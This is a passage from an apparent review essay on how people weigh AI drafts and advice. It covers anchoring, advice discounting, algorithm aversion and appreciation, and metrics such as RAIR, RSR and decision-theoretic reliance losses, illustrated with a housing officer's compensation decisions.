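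Collins objects that the participants were trusting a figure that the researchers had given them and the practice cases had confirmed. Anyone who uses a fallible source will do worse when it is wrong, and the only way to avoid this is to ignore the source completely. He also points out that whatever made people less likely to follow wrong predictions made them less likely to follow right ones. He suspects that if the AI really had been 85% accurate, the researchers would have worried that people followed it too little.

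The mathematics in Rastogi and colleagues' own paper helps to show why the two interpretations are so hard to separate. In their model, a person judges the odds of an answer by multiplying three things: the odds before seeing the case, the strength of the evidence in the case, and the strength of the AI's prediction. Each has an exponent that represents how much weight the person gives it. In simplified form:

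odds of the AI's answer = (prior odds)^γ × (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β

An unbiased person has exponents of 1, and anchoring bias means β is greater than 1. If the AI is equally accurate for both answers, a prediction that is right 85% of the time multiplies the odds by 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. One that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 0.60 / 0.40, or 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power of 4.3 also gives about 5.7. So an unbiased person who believes the AI is right 85% of the time will make the same choices as a badly biased person, with a β of 4.3, who knows the true figure is 60%.

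Collins is right that these experiments don't establish bias, but they don't rule it out either. If a further group had known the AI's true accuracy and followed the AI just as often, misplaced trust could not explain the result. Without such a group, the result is mainly a warning about misleading accuracy figures. If an office tests a program on easy cases and announces that it is 85% accurate, even careful, sensible staff could follow it too often.

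### Stopping early to save effort

The other main defence of following a first answer is that thinking takes time. Even someone who starts from a wrong answer could reach a good estimate by thinking for long enough, but the last improvements may not be worth the effort. Researchers call behaviour resource-rational if it makes the best use of limited time and mental capacity.

Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012) turned this idea into a model of anchoring. A person starts with a value, considers another one nearby, and tends to move to it if it seems more plausible. The person's guesses are biased towards the starting value at first, but after many steps they depend only on what the person knows. Someone who stops after a few steps will still have a biased guess, but it may be good enough.

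A simplified example shows why stopping early can be the best policy. Suppose the housing officer would settle on £420 after unlimited thought but starts from a draft that offers £100. Each round of thought halves the remaining gap, and the officer considers the effort of a round as bad as being wrong by £30. After three rounds, the gap has fallen from £320 to £40. A fourth would reduce it by only £20, which isn't worth the effort, so the officer stops at £380. If the effort of a round were only as bad as being wrong by £15, the officer would continue to £400. In both cases the offer is too low even though the officer has made the best use of the time.

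Unlike the older idea of insufficient adjustment, this model can explain why the estate agents moved only part of the way towards a plausible listing price. In the model, people keep comparing the starting point with other values even when it is plausible. Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, reports that a later version accounts for ten known features of anchoring. One is that paying people for accuracy reduces anchoring more reliably when they thought of the anchor themselves.

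The model predicts that people will adjust less when they lose more by taking time, and more when they lose more by being wrong. Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) confirmed both predictions in two experiments, for anchors that people generated themselves and for anchors that the researchers provided. But the four studies by Röseler and colleagues found that time limits had almost no effect on anchoring. The newer model allows people to move in either direction, but it still implies that people with less time should, on average, finish closer to the anchor. The evidence is therefore mixed on one of the central predictions of the rational account of stopping early.

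Whether stopping early is rational also depends on whose interests the reviewer weighs. The officer who stops at £380 saves a few minutes, but the tenant loses £40. If the officer has a daily target for letters, stopping even earlier may be rational for the officer but bad for everyone who receives a letter. A decision can therefore be rational in this sense without being good enough for the person it affects.

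Saving effort also doesn't explain why anyone would start from an irrelevant number. Lieder answers that in ordinary life a number in a question usually is a clue, so people have good reason to start from it. The effort account therefore relies on conversational inference, and both accounts have a problem if people still follow a number they know is meaningless.

### Prices set by chance

The best-known evidence that arbitrary numbers influence people's judgments comes from Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers led to real purchases. The fifth of students with the highest numbers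 offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

Ariely and colleagues considered whether people took the anchors as information. In later experiments, they paid students to listen to an unpleasant noise through headphones. Participants heard a sample first, so they knew what they were pricing. When the anchor came from their social security numbers, participants with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those with numbers above it asked for $5.76.

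A further experiment gave 44 students three anchor prices, each with a different but similarly unpleasant sound. One group saw 10, then 50, then 90 cents, and the other saw them in reverse. By the last sound, both groups had seen the same three prices, so the order shouldn't have mattered if they were combining the prices as evidence. If they were treating each price as a hint about the sound that came with it, the group that had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more. But that group asked for 45 cents and the other for 63, so the first price mattered more than the latest. This is difficult to explain as inference, though people may have taken the first price as a hint and then tried to be consistent.

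The social security study is weaker evidence than it looks, because some people may not regard the digits as meaningless. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (willingness to pay and willingness to accept), by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, reports that a third of participants in an earlier experiment with the same kind of anchor said they thought the number was informative. Fudenberg and his colleagues repeated the social security study with random numbers from a computer. In the original, the correlation between the anchor and the stated price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52 across the six products. In the repeat, it ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 when 79 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, stated selling prices, and all six correlations were close to zero when another 78 stated buying prices.

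One replication of the noise experiment is more disputed. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the experiment with 116 students in Bologna. Those who first considered 50 cents asked for 29% more than those who first considered 10 cents, a difference that could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.253). The difference in the original was 50%. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), the psychologists behind the blog Data Colada, replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* that the data were too noisy to distinguish no effect from a large one. Almost half of the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could not reduce them much. The three also reported successful repeats of the social security study, including one that Uri runs with students every year.

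The Bologna experiment is a poor test of the inference view. The researchers chose the 10- and 50-cent amounts themselves, so participants could reasonably take them as a hint about the going rate.

In a cleaner test in Amsterdam, 316 students each rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90. They said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, then gave the lowest price they would accept. Because they had rolled the die themselves, they had little reason to believe the number contained information about the wine. The half with higher rolls asked for an average of €6.07 and the half with lower rolls €5.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the experiments by Fudenberg and colleagues, this suggests that prices people know to be random have little or no effect on what they will pay or accept for ordinary goods.

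If following a first answer is mostly reasonable inference, explaining where a number came from should weaken its influence. Ioannidis (2023), in *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, tested this online by giving people different amounts of information about how the anchor had been set. Anchoring became stronger when people received more information, the opposite of what he had predicted. Perhaps a longer explanation drew more attention to the number, or made people think it must matter. The result is a problem for anyone who expects reviewers to discount a draft once they understand how little went into it.

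The inference view has more trouble explaining estimates of facts and professional judgments. Defenders can reply that the people whose estimates shifted toward a number from a wheel of fortune, or the German legal professionals whose judgments shifted toward a roll of a pair of dice, suspected that the number had a hidden purpose. That reply is less convincing for Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's participants, who followed advice that the researchers had described as useless.

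Inference therefore seems to explain much of why some anchors are stronger than others, including why people follow a source they believe is accurate and why a price they know is random hardly affects what they ask for a bottle of wine. But it doesn't explain why a number people have good reason to ignore can still influence their estimates. An officer who knows the £100 in the draft is only a placeholder might ignore it completely, as the students in Amsterdam ignored their dice, or might still offer the tenant a little less because of it.

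## The view that reviewers give suggestions too little weight

Researchers who study advice tend to worry that people give it too little weight, the opposite problem from anchoring. In their experiments, people usually move towards a second opinion, but not far enough to benefit fully from it. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting: giving one's own first opinion more weight than equally good advice. If reviewers treat drafts this way, warning them not to be swayed by a good program's drafts could make their decisions worse.

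Nearly all the evidence comes from people who gave their own answer before they saw the advice, so it is unclear how much of it applies to reviewers of drafts.

### How far people move towards advice

In Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997), participants were trained to a low, medium or high level on a judgment task and then received advice. Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004) reports that they moved about 20–30% of the way towards the advice. Accuracy was apparently only one of their reasons. Experienced participants took some advice even from novices, as if reluctant to turn down help completely. They also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as sharing responsibility for a possible mistake.

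In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) studied egocentric discounting and how advisers gain and lose a reputation. People formed an opinion of an adviser quickly, and a good reputation seemed easier to lose than to gain. If a program makes a few visible mistakes in its first week, reviewers might therefore give its suggestions too little weight long after its developers have fixed it.

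Yaniv's 2004 paper gives the clearest example of discounting. In the first study, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 historical events, then saw each question again with another student's estimate and gave a final answer. They earned a bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average. In the paper's sample question, a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and the adviser says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint of the two guesses, 1867.5, is almost exactly right. But the students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, which would move the student's answer only to about 1885. Only two of the 30 students had an average weight of 0.5 or more, although the advisers were on average slightly more accurate than the students they advised.

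Later work suggests that 0.27 is fairly typical. Researchers often cite Soll and Larrick's 2009 figure of about 0.30, and Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis found an average of 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.37 to 0.42). They also found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, so the true average may be lower. The best predictor of the weight was what people had been told about the adviser. When they had been told nothing to suggest that the advice was good or bad, the weight was 0.35 for questions with a definite answer and 0.55 for subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts and ratings. Many of reviewers' decisions, including how much compensation a cold winter deserves, are closer to the subjective or uncertain kind.

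These averages can hide very different behaviour. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 individual decisions from 49 studies, separating people who declined the advice, adopted it completely or compromised. Compromise was the most common choice overall, but in some studies people declined more often than they compromised. Complete adoption was relatively rare. A reviewer who must approve or reject a label can't compromise, so it is hard to apply an average weight to that kind of work.

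### Why researchers use equal weighting as the benchmark

Averaging works because people make different mistakes. When two estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth, as in the Suez example, much of the error cancels. When both fall on the same side, the midpoint's error is still no larger than the average of the two errors.

Suppose the reviewer's and the adviser's errors are independent and neither tends to guess too high or too low. If the reviewer's typical error is s, the adviser's is a, and the reviewer gives the advice a weight of w, then:

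(typical error of the final answer)² = (1 − w)² × s² + w² × a²

The best weight is s² / (s² + a²). For two equally accurate people this is 0.5, and the final error is 71% of what either would make alone. A weight of 0.3 gives 76%, and Bailey and colleagues' average of 0.39 gives 72%. So a person who consistently moves 39% of the way is almost as accurate as one who moves halfway.

Yaniv's data show the same thing. The best weights, calculated afterwards from the correct dates, averaged 0.44. The advice had already reduced the students' average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Increasing every weight by 0.17, the difference between 0.27 and 0.44, would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%.

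Discounting does more harm in two situations. In the first, people choose between the answers instead of combining them. Someone who adopts equally good advice 39% of the time and ignores it otherwise also gives it an average weight of 0.39, but their final answers are no more accurate than their original ones if the choice is unrelated to which answer is better. In the second, the adviser is much better than the reviewer. If a program's typical error is half the reviewer's, the best weight for its answer is 0.8. A reviewer who gives it 0.39 ends up with 64% of their original error, compared with 56% for equal weighting and 50% for copying the program.

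A weight of 0.5 is a sensible benchmark for advice from a colleague but may be far too low for a good program or too high for a poor one. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* notes that averaging is very effective under many different assumptions, but that relying on the best judges can beat it when there is enough data to identify them. In Soll and Larrick's model, whether to average or rely on one person depends on how much the two people differ in ability, how likely the decision-maker is to notice the difference, and how far their information overlaps. An office that has never measured its drafts' accuracy doesn't know how the drafts compare with its reviewers, so it can't tell whether a weight of 0.4 is too low.

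### Why people favour their own opinion

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's, which makes their own opinion seem stronger. If so, people who know more about a subject should discount advice more, because they can think of more reasons for their own answer. Yaniv found this pattern among the students, with the more accurate half giving advice a weight of 0.20 and the less accurate half 0.33.

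In a second study with 48 students, the more knowledgeable half gave nearby advice a weight of 0.33 and distant advice only 0.17. The less knowledgeable half gave weights between 0.44 and 0.53, so they hardly discounted advice. But in a third study, where a computer created the advice by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years, the less knowledgeable students' weights fell to between 0.30 and 0.38.

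If Yaniv is right, a draft letter should influence a reviewer more than a bare figure, because the reviewer can read the reasons in it. But those reasons may be bad. A language model that writes a fluent paragraph for every answer would let reviewers see the adviser's reasons as well as their own, without making the answer any more likely to be correct.

People may also discount advice because they think they are better than the adviser. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, by Soll and Mannes, tested this explanation alongside Yaniv's and found that neither accounted for the size of the effect. Participants tended to average two other people's estimates, but when one of the estimates was their own, they often ignored the other, even though they had received identical feedback about past accuracy. They evidently knew how to average, but something about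 one estimate being their own kept them from doing so.

Culture seems to make some difference, though the evidence is mixed. *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* found that Chinese participants used advice more than German participants, but still less than they should have. Bailey and colleagues, however, found no relationship between how much weight people gave advice and how individualistic their country is.

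### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The best-known argument that people underuse algorithms comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). Participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether their pay would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Those who had seen the model's forecasts, including its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human forecaster. Participants seemed to forgive a person's errors more easily than a model's.

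The same three researchers found a partial remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. One group could adjust every forecast by up to 10 points, and another could change 10 of the forecasts by any amount. Overall performance improved, but Collins points out that this was largely because more people chose the model. He used the published data to compare the final forecasts of those who chose it with the model's own forecasts. The small adjustments made almost no difference to accuracy, while the group that could change 10 forecasts freely made its forecasts less accurate.

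A draft that a reviewer can edit is much like these adjustable forecasts. The freedom to edit may make reviewers more willing to accept the draft, even if their edits don't improve it. Algorithm aversion therefore may not keep an office from relying too heavily on drafts.

Logg, Minson and Moore reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). They gave people the same advice but described it as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. In one experiment, participants estimated how heavy a person was from a photograph. They gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. Experienced forecasters, however, gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

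Despite their names, the two findings are not hard to reconcile. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants avoided a model after watching it make mistakes, often in favour of their own judgment. Logg and colleagues compared two outside sources, and their participants had not seen the algorithm fail. A person can trust an algorithm more than they trust a stranger but less than they trust themselves. A weight of 0.45 is consistent with this, since it is slightly below half.

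Recent evidence doesn't show a strong preference for either one's own judgment or advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), people made a forecast, saw one recommendation and then revised. The estimated weight on the recommendation was 0.65 for a company's AI, 0.55 for a personal AI and 0.55 for a human expert, but the confidence intervals were wide (0.42 to 0.79 for the company's AI and 0.37 to 0.71 for the human expert). Whether these people discounted advice also depends on the calculation. The 0.55 for the human expert comes from a method that gives more influence to cases where the advice was far from the first forecast. The usual weight of advice, averaged across participants, was 0.44.

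### When people and AI work together

If people follow good AI advice too little, a person working with an AI should often do worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 studies, found that the combination did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Results were better for creative tasks than for decisions.

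That average doesn't by itself show that people underuse AI, because a pair can do worse than its better member whether the reviewer follows the program too little or too much. Take the earlier example of a reviewer who is right in 700 of 1,000 cases and a program that is right in 850. If the reviewer follows the program in a random half of their disagreements, the pair gets 775 right. This is better than the reviewer alone but worse than the program, because the reviewer followed it too little. If the program is right in only 600 cases, the same policy gives 650, which is worse than the reviewer alone because the reviewer followed the program too much.

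Vaccaro and colleagues' more detailed results favour the first explanation. The combination tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI. So on average, people seem to have benefited from weaker systems without following them too far, but failed to benefit fully from stronger ones. However, a pair can also fall short because the person follows the AI in the wrong cases, and telling people to follow it more or less often wouldn't fix that.

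The meta-analysis covers studies published from 2020 to mid-2023, and today's AI systems are much more capable than the ones in those studies. If people still depart from AI advice about as often, doing so may harm their decisions more than it did then, at least in work where the AI now outperforms the person.

### Following advice that fits what one already believes

An average weight also doesn't show whose cases reviewers examine most closely. A reviewer might scrutinise a recommendation when it seems surprising and accept it quickly when it confirms a prejudice. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc call this selective adherence. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments they ran in the Netherlands to test for it, all about teachers' employment.

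In the first experiment, 605 participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, had the same result. It also varied whether the advice fitted a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. People followed the advice more often when it did, whether it came from an algorithm or a person.

The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no extra deference to the algorithm, but this time it found no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had made civil servants more aware of discrimination. Shortly before the experiment, the public had learned that the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory algorithm. This explanation is plausible, but nobody had measured the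 same civil servants before the scandal. The sample was larger than the one that showed selective adherence, so a smaller sample can't explain its absence. Offices could reasonably check for selective adherence, but these experiments found it in only one of the two samples tested.

### Whether discounting depends on having an opinion to defend

Whether people discount a suggestion or anchor on it may depend on whether they have already committed to an answer. People who have committed may defend their answer and move too little toward the suggestion, while people who see a draft first have no answer to defend and may stay too close to the draft. Both sets of findings would then hold for the people studied, and most reviewers of drafts would resemble the participants in the anchoring experiments.

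Studies that use the weight of advice can't test this idea, because everyone in them gave a first estimate. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) provides a better test. Students estimated the calories in various foods with the help of five or six other people's guesses. Some knew which food they were judging, while others saw only a letter in place of its name, so they could have no opinion of their own. The table shows the average error in calories.

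| Study | Participants | Did those who knew the food state a first estimate? | Error when they knew the food | Error when they didn't | Error of a simple average of the guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | Yes | 76.2 | 66.0 | about 55 |
| 2 | 89 | No | 76.0 | 66.1 | about 54 |
| 3 | 92 | No | 78.2 | 63.9 | about 57 |

Students did better when they didn't know which food they were judging. In the first study, those who knew the food kept their own first estimate 52.5% of the time, despite seeing five other guesses. The disadvantage of knowing the food was almost exactly the same size in the second study, where nobody asked for a first estimate, which suggests that commitment to a stated answer did not cause it.

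Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel conclude that people form an opinion as soon as they know the question, and then favour the guesses that fit it. They doubt that commitment matters much here, because the students worked alone on neutral questions and earned money for accuracy. Their conclusion is a serious problem for the simplest version of the reconciliation, because a housing officer who has read the tenant's file probably has some idea of the right answer before opening the draft, even without writing it down. But the students could choose a guess they liked from several, whereas a reviewer usually sees a single draft.

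More recent work suggests that stating an opinion first does matter, at least for some tasks. In *A Holistic Bayesian Approach to Addressing Measurement Reactivity*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) had people estimate the calories in 40 recipes from photographs. One group of 196 stated a first estimate for every recipe, while another 148 did so for only some. For the rest, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate what each person would probably have said, based on that person's other answers and the first group's answers. They estimated that people were more willing to consider advice, and gave it more weight, when they had not stated a first estimate.

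This supports the reconciliation, although the result depends on how well the model estimated the missing opinions. It also didn't hold as clearly in another task. *Measuring Persuasion Without Measuring a Prior Belief* (Himmelstein, 2023) found that an existing model of advice-taking fitted people's predictions of baseball games poorly when they hadn't stated a first opinion. *The Effect of Explicit Prior Judgment Elicitation on Belief Change*, a 2026 conference abstract by Himmelstein and Budescu, reports that not asking for a first estimate in a probability forecasting task led to hidden confirmation bias, so people can apparently defend a view they have never stated. It also made their forecasts less accurate.

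*Pushing away from representative advice* (Rader, Soll and Larrick, 2015) provides the clearest evidence that people don't simply stick to whatever they see first. Across five studies, people who saw advice before forming their own judgment gave fewer answers close to it than people who judged first. In one study, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Some Advice on Advice*, 605 people guessed a stranger's age from a photograph. The advice was the median guess from a separate group. People who saw the advice before the photograph had less confidence in it and guessed further from it, some higher and some lower.

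Rader and colleagues found this effect by counting how many guesses fell close to the advice. Comparing averages would have missed it. If the advice is 40 and people's guesses scatter evenly around it, their average guess is 40, the same as if they had all copied the advice.

Seeing advice first had the opposite effect when the advice was bad. In another experiment, with 1,232 people, some received age estimates that were far too high or too low, such as 20 or 60 for a 40-year-old man. Those who saw this advice first stayed closer to it and were less accurate than those who had already made a guess. So people who saw advice first followed bad advice too much and good advice too little, which is worse than either anchoring or discounting alone. People who received advice in either order still did better than people who received none.

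Himmelstein and Budescu suggest that people moved away from advice about ages but not calories because they thought they knew more about ages. This fits Yaniv's finding that people with less knowledge discount advice less. If they are right, a reviewer's confidence in the subject would matter at least as much as whether the draft comes first. An experienced officer might find fault with a good draft, and a new officer might accept a bad suggestion.

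Order still matters when people have other information to work with. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people descriptions of four products, followed by an AI summary of customer reviews and some of the reviews, in either order. Participants rated each product after every step. The AI summary had more influence when it came before the reviews, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants had already rated the product from its description, so having a stated opinion didn't protect them from the summary's influence. Reading the reviews first weakened that influence because it gave people evidence of their own to weigh against the summary. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes changed their judgments more.

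A reviewer who has no opinion and little evidence could still decline to decide, but advice seems to make this less likely. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to suspend judgment, even when the advice was wrong and they were paid for accuracy. A reviewer who would otherwise have sent the tenant's file back for more information may approve the draft because it supplies an answer.

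## How to tell appropriate reliance from excessive reliance

The same records can support any of the three views. Suppose a reviewer's final answers match the draft in 88 of 100 cases. Someone worried about bias will suspect that the reviewer gave in too easily. A defender of reasonable inference will reply that the drafts were probably good, and a researcher who studies advice may ask how many of the 12 rejected drafts were right. To settle the argument, they need a shared standard for what the reviewer should have done.

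The usual standard is appropriate reliance, which means following a suggestion when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. The most common measure was the accuracy of people's final decisions, and eight experiments also reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure shows whether people followed the correct suggestions.

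Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show the problem with using agreement to measure reliance. Suppose an AI is right in seven of ten yes-or-no decisions, and a person follows it in seven, an agreement rate of 70%. If the person follows the seven right answers and overrides the three wrong ones, all ten final decisions are right. If the person instead follows all three wrong answers and overrides three right ones, only four are right. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad would average 58% correct at the same agreement rate.

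Their calculations also imply that a high rate of overrides can guarantee worse decisions. If a program is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who overrides more than 20% of its yes-or-no answers must be less accurate than the program, even if the reviewer catches every error. An office could easily cause this by setting a quota of overrides to prove that its staff were checking the answers.

Average accuracy has a similar weakness. In another example from Schoeffer and colleagues, people follow half of the answers from an AI that is 70% accurate, and half of their decisions are right. Two kinds of explanation each raise their accuracy to 60%. With one, they follow only 30% of the answers but override every wrong one, while with the other they follow 90% and override none of the wrong ones. An office that looked only at accuracy would think the explanations worked equally well.

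### Counting the decisions that the draft changed

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a way to score reviewers that uses only the cases where the AI could have changed the answer. The reviewer answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. If the first two answers are the same, nobody can tell from the final one whether the reviewer relied on the AI, so the researchers leave those cases out. They calculate two ratios from the rest:

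relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the reviewer switched to the right answer / cases where the reviewer was first wrong and the AI right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the reviewer kept the right answer / cases where the reviewer was first right and the AI wrong

An ideal reviewer would score 100% on both. The table shows an invented example with 100 yes-or-no cases.

| Who was right at first? | Cases | What the reviewer did | Right in the end |
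|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | Kept the answer | 60 |
| Only the draft | 20 | Switched in 14 | 14 |
| Only the reviewer | 10 | Kept the answer in 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 10 | Kept the answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 80 |

RAIR is 14/20, or 70%, and RSR is 6/10, or 60%. Agreement with the draft rises from 70% before the reviewer sees it to 88% afterwards. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, which is also the accuracy of the draft alone. The reviewer overrides the draft 12 times and is right in six of them, so the overrides produce no net gain in accuracy.

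Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only if the final decisions are more accurate than both the person and the AI alone. This happens when:

RSR × cases where only the reviewer was right > (1 − RAIR) × cases where only the AI was right

In the example, both sides equal 6, so the reviewer narrowly fails. This test is demanding and sometimes impossible to pass. If a program is right in every case where a reviewer is right, and in many others, the reviewer can do no better than copy it, but copying it would not count as appropriate reliance under this definition.

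An older measure counts negative consultations, in which a person gives up a right first answer for a wrong suggestion. Rosbach and colleagues list *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) among the studies that examined these reversals, and credit a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and colleagues with proposing them as a measure of automation bias. The reviewer in the example has four, which is 4% of all cases but 40% of the cases where one was possible, so a rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. The medical studies in Goddard's review reported rates of 6% to 11%. The count also leaves out the 14 wrong answers that the reviewer corrected using the draft, so on its own it measures only the harm drafts do.

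RAIR and RSR have to be read together. A reviewer who followed the draft in a random 60% of disagreements would have a RAIR of 60% and an RSR of 40%. Whatever the rate, random following gives scores that add up to about 100%. The reviewer in the example has a total of 130%, which suggests some ability to tell good drafts from bad.

This check changes how one reads Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the cases so that the AI was right in half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR 71.9%. They took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But participants switched to the AI's answer in 29.6% of cases when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, so they seem to have mostly kept their first answers and barely distinguished good advice from bad. When the AI highlighted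 the words behind its answer, these switching rates were 38.9% and 30.6%, which is a modest improvement.

Other explanations raise one score but lower the other. Casolin and colleagues found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, which suggests they mainly made people more willing to follow the AI. A combined score can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people correctly overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

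### Relying too much, or in the wrong cases

RAIR and RSR depend on how decisions turn out. RSR falls when a reviewer follows a draft that turns out to be wrong, even if the reviewer had good reason to think it was 85% likely to be right. Anyone who sees following a draft as mostly reasonable inference would object that the reviewer made the right choice and was unlucky.

Ziyang Guo and colleagues offer an alternative in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare the reviewer with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the reviewer's first answer and the AI's answer, and who knows how often each is right in cases of that kind. The ideal decision-maker picks whichever answer has the better expected result. Guo and colleagues then calculate four results, which would be as follows for the 100 cases if the ideal decision-maker could always tell who was right:

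| Result | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Baseline: always using the draft, or always the reviewer's first answer, whichever is better | 80 |
| What the reviewer achieved | 80 |
| The best anyone could do while following the draft as often as the reviewer did | 88 |
| Benchmark: the ideal decision-maker | 90 |

The third result depends on how often the reviewer followed the draft, which was in 18 of the 30 disagreements. Someone who followed it equally often, but only when it was right, would get those 18 cases right and miss the other two in which the draft was right. They would also keep all 10 of the right first answers. Adding the 60 cases where both the draft and the first answer were right gives 88 correct decisions.

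The reviewer fell 10 cases short of the benchmark. Two of these are reliance loss, which comes from following the draft too often or too rarely overall. The other eight are discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, so here the losses would be 20% and 80%.

By this standard, the reviewer relied on the draft slightly too little, following it in 60% of disagreements when the ideal was 67%. Schoeffer and colleagues would describe the same decisions as over-reliance, because the reviewer's final answers matched the draft in 88% of cases and the draft was right in only 80%. The two definitions give different results because of the 10 cases that the reviewer and the draft both got wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues count these as following wrong advice, while Guo and colleagues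 leave them out because following the draft changed nothing. It helps to check which definition a study used before accepting its claim of over-reliance.

The benchmark of 90 is also too high, because it assumes that the files always contain enough information to tell who is right. Suppose the only useful clue is a missing signature. The draft is right in 17 of the 20 disagreements where the signature is present, and the reviewer is right in seven of the 10 where it is missing. The best policy is to follow the draft unless the signature is missing, which gives 60 + 17 + 7 = 84 correct decisions. Six of the reviewer's 10 apparent losses were therefore unavoidable. RAIR and RSR would be the same whether or not those losses were avoidable, so they don't measure how much better the reviewer could have done.

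In real experiments, almost every case is different and researchers can't see directly which clues were useful, so Guo and colleagues estimate a range for the benchmark. For the upper end, they treat each case as unique, which amounts to judging with hindsight. For the lower end, they group similar cases and find the best policy for each group.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to a 2021 experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI too often, and the original researchers suspected that this was why explanations hadn't helped. Guo and colleagues found that following it too often lowered performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so telling people to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much. They also reanalysed an earlier experiment with hotel reviews, where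 the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their answers. That experiment therefore had little chance of showing that people and AI together do better than the AI alone.

For an office with a small set of records, RAIR and RSR are easier to calculate and show which kind of mistake reviewers make. The decision-theoretic approach is more useful for choosing a remedy. It can also treat some errors as worse than others, which matters if wrongly refusing a benefit does more harm than wrongly granting one. But it only works when the reviewer chooses between two answers, so it doesn't yet cover an officer who would have offered £420 without a draft but settles on £380 after reading one that offers £100.

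### The limits of scoring against a right answer

All of these measures need a right answer and a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the draft. They may also need many cases. RSR in the example is based on only 10 decisions, so a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) covers 736 decisions by 46 physicians, whose RAIR and RSR were both between 64% and 65%, but only 48 of them counted towards RSR. Fewer decisions count towards RSR as programs improve, because the programs make fewer errors for reviewers to resist.

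RAIR and RSR leave out cases where the reviewer and the draft agree, so they can also miss errors that the draft contributed to. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A reviewer who was about to recheck their own wrong answer might stop after seeing the same answer in the draft.

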